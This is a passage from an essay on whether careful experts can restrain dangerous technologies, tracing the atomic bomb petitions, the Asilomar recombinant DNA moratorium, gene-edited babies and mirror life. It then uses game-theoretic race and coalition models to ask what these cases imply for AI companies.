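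Szilard then organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Seventy people signed the final version in July. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to interfere. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves held on to it until August, when an assistant to the secretary of war marked it secret and filed it. Ord writes that Byrnes blocked the petition, but Ord may be thinking of the memorandum Szilard had brought Byrnes in the spring.

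Truman never saw the petition, so we can't know whether it would have changed his mind. He also had advice from an official panel of four scientists, who disagreed with the Chicago group. The panel included the head of Los Alamos and the most eminent physicist at Chicago. A politician who wanted to follow expert advice would have had to decide which experts to follow.

### The plan for international control

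After the war, the scientists' ideas briefly became American policy. Bush had been urging the secretary of war to support international control, and in September 1945 he warned Truman about a secret arms race. In March 1946 a State Department committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which drew heavily on Oppenheimer's thinking. It concluded that inspections alone would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It proposed that an international authority control the world's supply of uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards. The plan depended on Soviet cooperation, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place.

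Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. In his speech on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005), he offered the delegates a choice "between the quick and the dead". Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) explains that the Soviets objected because they would have had to admit intrusive inspectors at once, in return for an American promise to disarm later. The two sides were still negotiating in 1949 when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957.

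Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these negotiations for lessons about governing other technologies. They find that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten everyone's existence, especially if international politics is already in upheaval, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also point out that everyone in 1946 had seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and that governments may have to act on a future technology without so vivid a warning.

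Bohr and Szilard had failed to persuade their superiors. In 1946 the superiors were largely persuaded, at least officially, but the plan failed because the United States could not get a rival to agree to it.

### "You must yourself be the decision-maker"

In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report for the consulting firm Bismarck Analysis, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that to influence decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Bohr and Szilard had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people, and the politicians still ignored them. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, accepts the weaker claim that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they are dealing with, but is not fully convinced that they must be the decision-makers themselves.

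*Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, Lerangis's 2021 article in Palladium magazine, contrasts Szilard with Vannevar Bush. In 1940 Bush wanted a new weapons research agency that would report straight to the president. He lobbied the army, Congress and Roosevelt's closest adviser before asking to meet Roosevelt, who then approved the agency in less than ten minutes. Bush's allies were university administrators used to working in a hierarchy, and he left most policy questions to the generals and politicians. Szilard could get scientists to sign petitions, but he had no organisation behind him and wanted a say in everything.

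Bush's career supports Langosco's weaker version better than the strong one. He did not make the decisions in 1940 or 1941, but he changed what the president decided. However, he was offering Roosevelt a way to win the war, which Roosevelt already wanted to do. Burja and Lerangis could fairly say that such influence is unreliable, since it disappears when the adviser wants something the leader does not.

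Truman had all the formal power that Szilard lacked, but he could not establish international control on his own either, because his government's plan needed Stalin's consent.

### Were Szilard and Bohr a fair test?

One of several objections Langosco's readers raised to the thesis was that the scientists were experts on making the bomb, not on using it, so the generals and politicians had no reason to defer to them about Japan or the Soviet Union. This is a reasonable defence of Byrnes, because understanding fission does not help anyone predict how Stalin will react to an offer. The defence is weaker on questions that did depend on physics, such as how soon another country could build a bomb. The Chicago scientists worried about the arms race partly because they knew that the basic science could not stay secret.

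The same reader thought that Bohr and Szilard failed mainly because it was very hard to persuade governments to give up an advantage to a dictatorship they distrusted, during a total war or just after one. Scientists have done better when governments had less to lose, as with the treaty protecting the ozone layer or the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. If the reader is right, the Manhattan Project is an example of how experts do in the worst circumstances, and a prediction of how they usually do would be too pessimistic if it were based on that case.

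Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that a community of American experts later played a key role in creating nuclear arms control. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders depended on the experts' theories and models to imagine one. The experts' ideas spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Most of these experts were never decision-makers. But Adler also finds that they belonged to several factions, and that politicians chose which of their ideas to adopt. They also had far more time than Bohr did, since the treaty came 27 years after Hiroshima.

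The public also helped the experts. In 1946 Szilard campaigned in the newspapers and in Congress to take the nuclear programme away from the army, and Congress put it under civilian control. In the 1950s protests against radioactive fallout pushed President Eisenhower's government towards talks on a test ban, an idea he had not favoured at first. Szilard had more success appealing to voters and legislators than he had in his private meeting with Byrnes.

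### What carries over to AI

The clearest difference is that companies, not an army, develop advanced AI. Groves could decide how to build the bomb but not whether to drop it, whereas the head of an AI company can usually decide both how to build a model and whether to release it. If Burja and Lerangis are right, careful people should try to run these companies rather than advise them. Premise 3 is easier to satisfy for a chief executive than it was for Szilard, although boards and investors can still intervene.

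That freedom may not last. Lerangis wonders whether Szilard would have kept control of the bomb project if he had owned it, or "simply lost a bigger fight". The physicists lost their influence over the bomb soon after they convinced the government that it mattered. An AI executive who proves that a system could decide wars might likewise lose control of it to generals and ministers.

Ordinary employees are more like the Chicago scientists, because they can object but not decide. They are freer than those scientists were, though. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and criticise it in public, whereas Groves put Szilard under surveillance and looked for evidence to prosecute him. Few of the petition's signers could continue in weapons work after the war.

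Ord expects AI developers to keep secrets no better than Los Alamos did, where important ideas reached the Soviets between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that developers must do safety research alongside the rest of their work, because rivals would be too close behind for them to build a powerful system first and work out how to control it afterwards.

AI developers also have no calculation like the one that reassured Teller. His group could work out from known physics whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and the answer applied to every country's bomb. Nobody can yet calculate whether a superintelligent system would be safe, so experts are likely to disagree about it, as they did about bombing Japan. An executive who sides with the pessimists can hold back the company's own model, but would need rival companies' agreement to stop theirs, much as Truman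 needed Stalin's.

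## Recombinant DNA: a small field that held itself back

Bohr and Szilard failed because the politicians above them disagreed. The molecular biologists of the 1970s controlled their own experiments, but a pause would work only if competing laboratories stopped too. Premise 3 requires the few to act on their judgement despite their rivals as well as their superiors, and in this case the rivals did stop. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, studied the episode for MIRI to find lessons for people preparing for advanced AI.

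Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies it every time it divides, and may also make the proteins the added genes encode.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Robert Pollack, who taught the course, insisted that the experiment stop at once. He feared that the bacteria would escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people.

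Pollack had no authority over Berg, who was annoyed and argued back. But Berg also asked other colleagues, and most were critical. One of them, David Baltimore, recalled that they thought the chance of harm was small but could not say it was zero. Mertz told Berg she would not go on with the project, and in early 1972 he called off the experiment.

Berg's group were experts in DNA but not in infection. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that most early researchers in the field had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and didn't know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. Microbiologists had to point out the danger to them. Andrew Lewis, a scientist at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had made hybrids of SV40 and a human virus, and wanted to send samples only to laboratories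 that understood the risk and could contain the viruses.

Berg's method was slow and difficult, so few people could have copied it. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted overwhelmingly to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the hazards. A smaller majority voted to publish the letter.

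The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which met in April 1974. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, the committee asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would give them genes from viruses that cause tumours. The committee wrote that it feared new infectious DNA whose properties, in a phrase quoted by *Trust in Science*, "cannot be completely predicted in advance".

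The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Nobody is known to have defied it, whereas Joliot-Curie defied Szilard's 1939 appeal not to publish.

### The Asilomar conference

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide whether to end the moratorium, and on what terms. More than fifty participants came from outside the United States. The organisers also invited lawyers and about 15 journalists.

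The discussion was heated, and the organisers doubted until the end that it would produce any agreement. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked to speak, described what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone. His talk frightened the audience, and by most accounts it made them more willing to accept restrictions the next day.

The conference recommended that research resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical safeguards, such as better laboratory design, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. The conference advised postponing a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any safeguard then available.

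In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these recommendations. NIH provided most of the field's money and made compliance a condition of its grants. It relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and has revised them nearly 30 times.

### How well the restraint held

Grace found that everyone observed the moratorium, including scientists who disagreed with it, although nobody enforced it. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, sensibly adds that this is true as far as anyone can tell. The organisms turned out to be harmless, so no outbreak would have exposed a secret violation.

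Violating the moratorium would have been easy. Berg later said that once the simpler method existed, making recombinant DNA "could literally be a high school science experiment". Training a frontier AI model takes a huge data centre and a great deal of money, so far fewer organisations would have to hold back, and in that respect the biologists had the harder task.

The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, and critics expected those companies to ignore the rules. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation, and Berg thought that industry conformed better than almost any university. He thought this was because companies had built their plants and laboratories in the middle of communities, where angry neighbours could have picketed them and shut them down, and secure buildings cost less than a shutdown.

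Baltimore and Berg helped to organise the conference and were looking back forty years later. Yi describes a less orderly period. In November 1974, with the moratorium in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. Boyer's efforts to commercialise it led to the founding of Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to clone the gene for insulin. During that race, UCSF scientists broke the rules that had come out of Asilomar. UCSF is a university, so this doesn't contradict what Berg said about companies, but it suggests that compliance became less reliable once there was a valuable prize.

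The danger was, in Grace's words, "close to non-existent". Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years without any documented harm to public health. Biologists have since learned that organisms exchange DNA in nature all the time. They still disagree about whether they should have known in 1975 that the danger was small. Berg thought caution was reasonable when nobody had data. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind and voted against the conference's statement.

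### If the danger had been real

Since the danger was not real, the guidelines could not prevent a disaster. Grace therefore asks what would have happened in two other situations.

In one scenario, recombinant DNA is as dangerous as the more worried scientists feared, but the evidence in 1975 is the same, so laboratories adopt the same precautions. She thinks these would have helped somewhat, though the weakened bacteria were hardier than people believed. Scientists had removed a gene the bacteria needed to make part of their own food, and expected them to starve outside the laboratory. The geneticist George Church later found that they could live on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which are common in sewers and the gut.

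How much the precautions would have helped depends on what a single escape would do. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that the precautions halve the rate. The precautions would prevent half the stomach aches if that were all the organism caused, but would delay the end of civilisation by only about a month if one escape quickly led to it. To have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an escape, the laboratories would have to cut the rate to about one every 95 years, a more than thousandfold reduction.

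In the other situation, the scientists examine the research more closely and come to think it is very dangerous. They can move many experiments into stricter categories. But they have no better safeguards for experiments already in the strictest category, so the only option is not to do those experiments.

Grace thinks there is little evidence about whether the scientists would have stopped most of the field's work if necessary, because a complete halt would have been a far greater sacrifice than any they made. She is especially unsure what they would have done if the research had seemed dangerous but nobody could prove it. A sizeable minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science. Many others wanted to get back to work and to keep the government out of it.

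The moratorium delayed certain experiments for about seven months, and the scientists' competitors waited too. Scientists willing to give up their careers to protect the public would have complied, but so would those willing to lose seven months and not much more, so we can't tell from their behaviour in 1974 which kind they were. Nobody had to give up a fortune to avoid a proven danger. The closest they came to that was the insulin race, in which some of them broke the rules.

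### The conditions that helped, and whether AI shares them

The field was small, and many of its leaders knew one another. Baltimore and Berg discussed Berg's experiment over pizza one night. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg and about eighty other people drank beer and argued about the hazards until midnight. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach in a larger and more competitive field. The heads of the leading AI companies are also few enough to fit around a table, but their companies employ thousands of people, and developers in another country are only months behind. Biologists also depended mainly on other biologists for their reputations, whereas AI executives have to satisfy investors and customers.

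A laboratory that ignored NIH's guidelines could lose its grants. No one had similar financial control over private research, and no one has it over AI companies. They get their money from many investors and customers, none of whom can set safety rules for the whole industry. The nearest substitute is control over advanced chips, which a few governments could use in a similar way. But NIH was already paying for the research, so it only had to add a condition to its grants.

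Commercial interest was still slight in 1975. A few companies attended the conference, including Eli Lilly, a major producer of insulin, but publicly funded scientists led the field. Berg thought this was essential, and in 2008 he warned that once company scientists dominate research, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of agreement. AI fails this condition more clearly than any other, because the frontier developers are companies and the models are their products. In biology, commerce gave companies a reason to build secure laboratories, but Berg believed that it also ended Congress's interest in banning the research.

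Fear of legislation was a strong motive. Sydney Brenner, another organiser, repeatedly told the conference that if scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them and the government might step in. AI companies have some of the same motive, and European law already applies to them. But the threat of legislation works only if legislators seem willing to act, and a government that considers AI vital to national power may prefer not to regulate its AI companies.

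Fear of being sued applies to AI too, at least for ordinary accidents, but it gives much less protection against the worst ones. Sundaram observes that even the richest insurer could not pay out after human extinction. The same is true of a company being sued. If an accident would already bankrupt the company, the threat of larger damages gives it no extra financial reason to avoid one that kills everyone.

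Finally, scientists lost fairly little by waiting, though not everyone thought so at the time. Watson complained that for a couple of years he thought about regulations instead of science. But universities kept paying their staff, and a scientist who waited did not fall behind rivals who also waited. AI companies have paused some of their own work for short periods. A company that paused for longer could lose the lead, and with it the money to train its next model, unless its rivals paused too.

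### Who made the decision

The organisers of Asilomar planned to present their report without a vote because, as one of them admitted, they expected to lose. The participants insisted on voting and then supported the report overwhelmingly. No more than five or six people raised their hands against any part of it. The organisers then edited the text, and some people complained that the final version differed from the one they had approved.

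Stanley Cohen, who had worked with Boyer on the new technique, said that people with contrary views were afraid to express them. If he was right, the scientists agreed less than the near-unanimous vote suggested. But Cohen disliked the restrictions and may have wanted to believe that others secretly did too.

The scientists were also poor judges of their own work. Berg noticed that they readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. That could be because they knew more about their own experiments, but Pollack suspected himself of bias too. He said that "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work, and that he would probably have found reasons not to worry if he had needed the technique himself. He worked close enough to the field to understand Berg's experiment, and he was free to object because he had nothing to lose by stopping it. Few people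 in AI are in that position, since most people who know the frontier models well work for the companies that build them.

At the opening session, Baltimore excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that participants mostly considered the experiments they wanted to do themselves. He also criticised the choice of participants, who included few health scientists and nobody representing environmental interests. He thought the organisers feared losing control if they invited a wider group.

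The decision to leave out weapons looks worse in hindsight. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the matter. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to develop weapons. The accidents that the conference worked to prevent, by contrast, did not happen. Still, a conference of biologists could hardly have stopped a secret military programme.

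Local people also objected to being left out. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the professors to speak in plain English. The council banned the research for three months, extended the ban to six, and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

The city then passed its own rules and became a world centre of biotechnology. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, say Biogen put its pilot plant there because the rules were clear and consistent. The two famous universities nearby must also have helped. Still, public control did not drive the industry away, as many scientists had feared it would.

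### The dispute over Asilomar as a model

Asilomar has become the standard example of scientists regulating themselves. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' freedom for a while, but has ended up producing "reactive distrust". Later disputes about genetically modified food fit his account, since scientists' assurances did not satisfy many people who had never had a say. But Berg points out that countries that ban such food accept medicines made with the same technique. If Asilomar's narrow membership were the main cause of the distrust, we would expect people to distrust the medicines too.

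In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise the use of the model for AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. In 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Blue and Hogan argue that this process let people with a financial interest in AI define the problem, and that it drew attention to speculative disasters and away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance.

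Blue and Hogan's criticism about public participation seems fair, because outsiders could read the principles but had no part in setting the agenda. Their claim that the process strengthened the industry's control is harder to reconcile with the pause letter, since they also say that a pause conflicts with the companies' pursuit of profit. If so, the letter's problem was that it had no power over the companies, not that it served them.

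Berg defends the original conference on the grounds that scientists gained the public's trust by raising the problem themselves, even though this set back their own work, and by letting reporters watch them argue. He says they left out the ethical questions because those still seemed remote, whereas they had to decide at once whether planned experiments were safe. A narrower question was also easier to agree on. Because the result was guidelines rather than a law, NIH could quickly relax them when the danger did not appear.

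These are good reasons to have experts make an urgent technical decision, but weaker reasons to let them choose which questions count as technical. Berg himself expected the model to fail on issues where money or deeply held values divide people, and most participants in a reunion at Asilomar in 2000 seem to have agreed. They concluded that biology had become too commercial and too polarised for the original approach.

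### Gene-edited babies

Gene editing later tested whether experts could still hold their field back. In 2015 Berg and Baltimore helped organise a meeting, partly modelled on Asilomar, about editing the genes of human embryos. At the end of that year an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

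In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Almost everyone in the field had held back, but it took only one person, He Jiankui, to create gene-edited babies. Berg had felt peer pressure through a phone call from someone he respected, but such pressure could not be relied on to reach every clinic in a worldwide field. The state could punish He Jiankui only after the births. Society could tolerate that because the edits could not spread from person to person like a virus. Punishing someone for releasing a dangerous organism, or for publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model, would not undo the release.

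Something similar has already happened on a small scale with Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers deliberately left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but Rice University reports that within a month a user had added the missing data and put the altered model online.

### Mirror life

The newest case, mirror life, is still undecided. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form to build their proteins and only one to build their DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The group, which included researchers who had worked towards making mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without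 strong new evidence that they would be safe.

The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted an international conference on the risks of mirror life in June 2025, and more than 125 scientists, safety officers, ethicists and officials joined a workshop in Washington that October, most of them online. In their report on the workshop, Gillum and colleagues list several points of agreement, including that work on individual mirror molecules should continue and that nobody should try to make self-replicating mirror organisms. For the steps in between, they suggest pausing at defined milestones to review the risks.

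The participants' own votes showed less agreement:

| Question | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should research aimed at creating mirror organisms be prohibited now? | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Should governments already be considering regulation? | 80% | 6% | 14% |

Perhaps many of the workshop's participants wanted scientists to hold back but did not yet want a legal ban. That would resemble the position at Asilomar, though these participants were far more willing to involve governments. However, opinions at one workshop are weak evidence about the whole field, and more than a third of those present said they did not know how risky mirror life would be.

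Restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because mirror organisms are a distant prospect and no company depends on them. But several mirror molecules are already in clinical trials as medicines. Drug developers may one day want mirror versions of ribosomes, the cell machinery that makes proteins, because these could produce such medicines more easily. Building them would also be a large step towards a mirror organism. If a company can make money from that step while other laboratories are being asked to wait, researchers will face a temptation that the biologists of 1974 mostly escaped.

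## What competition does to a careful minority

The biologists of 1974 could hold back without falling behind because their competitors held back too. Premise 3 also has to cover a harder case, in which a careful few act on their judgement while some of their rivals race ahead. Economists and game theorists have modelled that case in several ways. The numerical results depend on simplifying assumptions and aren't predictions about real companies, but the models help explain when careful developers can change the outcome and when they mostly lose the race.

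### A race in which care costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. It has four rules:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, with every value between 0 and m equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first and wins.
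4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number m measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions is worth one point. If m is 1, that point brings the least capable team level with the most capable one, but if m is 10, it seldom changes who wins.

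Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are n teams, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/m, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = m/(en), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Unless the teams are already at full safety, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves their precautions.

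If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones cut safety most, because they have little chance otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when m is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
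|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Numbers and enmity have the effects most people would expect. More surprisingly, ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. But in a later model, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, public knowledge of capabilities can make everyone better off when the race is less decisive.

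Extra teams can also make the race safer in one situation, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only unusually weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With m at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

### One team that refuses to cut corners

Every team in that equilibrium adjusts its level of safety to the competition. To see what a principled minority could do, suppose instead that one team always takes full precautions and its only rival takes none. This example uses the model's assumptions but is not a result from the paper.

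The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than one point. When m is at least 1, its chance of winning is (m − 1)² / (2m²), which is 12.5% for m = 2, 32% for m = 5 and 40.5% for m = 10. These are also the chances of a safe outcome, because in this model full precautions always work and a complete lack of them always leads to failure. The careful team's chance rises as skill matters more in the race, but it stays below 50% if the two teams are equally skilled on average.

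The number of careful teams also matters. When m is 5, one careful team facing four reckless ones wins about 7% of the time. Even four careful teams facing one reckless team win only 60% of the time between them, although they make up 80% of the field.

Careful companies sometimes defend cutting some precautions to stay ahead of people who would cut more. The example gives this a little support. With m at 2, a team that keeps two-thirds of its precautions produces a safe outcome 14.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% if it keeps them all. But once m reaches 3, keeping them all is better. A head start helps much more. A lead of one point makes up for all the careful team's precautions and restores even odds, so careful companies have a good reason to want the best engineers.

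### What a common rule adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares how fast companies would develop AI if each chose its own pace with how fast they would develop it if one rule bound them all. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake. Delay gives safety research time to reduce that hazard, so the model's results depend on how large a reduction a company requires before it will wait another month.

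Under a common rule, the answer is r, the rate at which the companies discount money they receive later. Gan sets it at 0.25% a month. The prize makes no difference, since somebody will win it whatever the pace. For one of N racing companies, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term is larger than r because each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The second is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With three companies, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month. A racing company therefore demands about 33 times as much safety from each month of delay as the industry would if it decided together.

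Gan then calculates how long it would take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule for three companies | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |

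If only one company slows to the common rule's pace, it achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, since each could gain by speeding up again. Forcing every company to do more safety research helps, but they respond by racing faster. When Gan raises safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 6% under the common rule.

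The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the racing companies would match that speed. The levels in the table are therefore assumptions more than findings. The large gap between racing and a common rule is more informative, but it too depends on the assumption that danger falls quickly as safety research accumulates. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and companies would not slow down whether they were racing or under a common rule.

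Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms using a different argument. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. They also find that once the market is large enough, firms race towards AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

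Gan's strangest result is that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is late and incomplete, and it reaches foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out. The result is therefore a poor argument for releasing model weights today, but it confirms that the hope of getting ahead is what drives the race in Gan's model.

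### The smallest coalition worth joining

If one careful company achieves little and a rule for everyone is out of reach, perhaps a few companies could hold back together. Schelling (1973) studied choices of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The title refers to hockey players who knew it was foolish not to wear a helmet but went without one because the others did. One player told *Newsweek* that if the league made helmets compulsory, everybody would wear one and nobody would mind.

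Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members are better off cooperating than if nobody cooperated, even though everyone outside the group benefits without cooperating. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are five AI developers, and being careful lowers a developer's own payoff by 2 but raises the payoff of each of the five, itself included, by 0.75.

| Careful developers | Each careful developer gets | Each of the others gets |
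|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.75 | – |

Two careful developers each lose 0.5, while three each gain 0.25, so k is 3. With three careful developers, the two outsiders get 2.25 each. If one of the three leaves and the other two carry on, the one that left gets 1.5 instead of 0.25, and the two that remain lose 0.5 each. If those two then stop being careful as well, everyone gets 0, and the one that left would have done better to stay. The coalition of three therefore lasts only if each member believes that the other two would stop being careful if it left.

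A larger coalition is harder to hold together. If one of four careful developers leaves, it gets 2.25 instead of 1. The other three still gain by continuing, so their threat to disband isn't very believable. Schelling noticed that a coalition can also be too large to attract the remaining outsiders. In this example, once three developers are careful, the other two could not profit from joining, even together, because each would give up 2 to gain 1.5.

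A careful minority can therefore sustain itself without everyone's agreement if it is large enough and its members watch one another. Its promises should also be conditional. A company that will hold back no matter what its partners do gives them no reason to stay in the group. A pledge that depends on rivals' conduct, as Anthropic's pledge to pause has since early 2026, could in principle help hold a group together, but it can also become an excuse for not holding back if no group ever forms.

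How many outsiders the coalition can tolerate depends on what it provides. Schelling compared a lighthouse with a limit on whaling. Shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse can come out ahead however many others use the light for free. But if enough ships hunt whales without limit, no number of restrained whalers can save the stock, and the restraint of some leaves more whales for the rest. Shared safety research is more like the lighthouse, while restraint in AI development is more like the whaling limit. Where safety depends on the least careful developer, the coalition has to include everyone.

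### When some developers have more influence

Schelling treated all participants as identical, but AI developers differ. In 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues modeled developers who race in pairs and copy whoever is doing well. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that skips precautions risks losing everything in a setback.

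When the prize is close, the result depends on the speed advantage. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of a setback is below 33%, even the group as a whole earns more when everyone is unsafe. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads on its own because setbacks ruin too many unsafe developers. Between 33% and 78%, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han's team saw this as the range where safety must be regulated.

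*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same developers on networks. Arranging them on a grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, changed almost nothing. Developers behaved noticeably more safely on networks where a few hubs have many connections. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers act safely whatever their rivals did, starting with the best connected. In a short race, converting the hubs in this way sharply reduced unsafe behaviour among the others. In a long race, converting only the best-connected developer out of 1,000 was usually enough to make the whole population safe.

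This is the most encouraging result for a competent minority in any of these models. It suggests that careful people should try to win over the most influential companies first.

This result depends heavily on how influence works in the simulation. Hubs earn more because they compete in more races, so others copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, most of the benefit of the unequal network disappeared. There are also few real AI companies, and they won't necessarily copy a careful rival that is losing customers. The simulations measure the fraction of developers that are unsafe, but in a weakest-link task a single unsafe developer may be enough to cause failure. In long races with little danger, the permanently safe developers also suppressed innovation that would have been useful.

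### Committed minorities and the 25% tipping point

People who hope that a few can change an industry's habits sometimes cite *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name.

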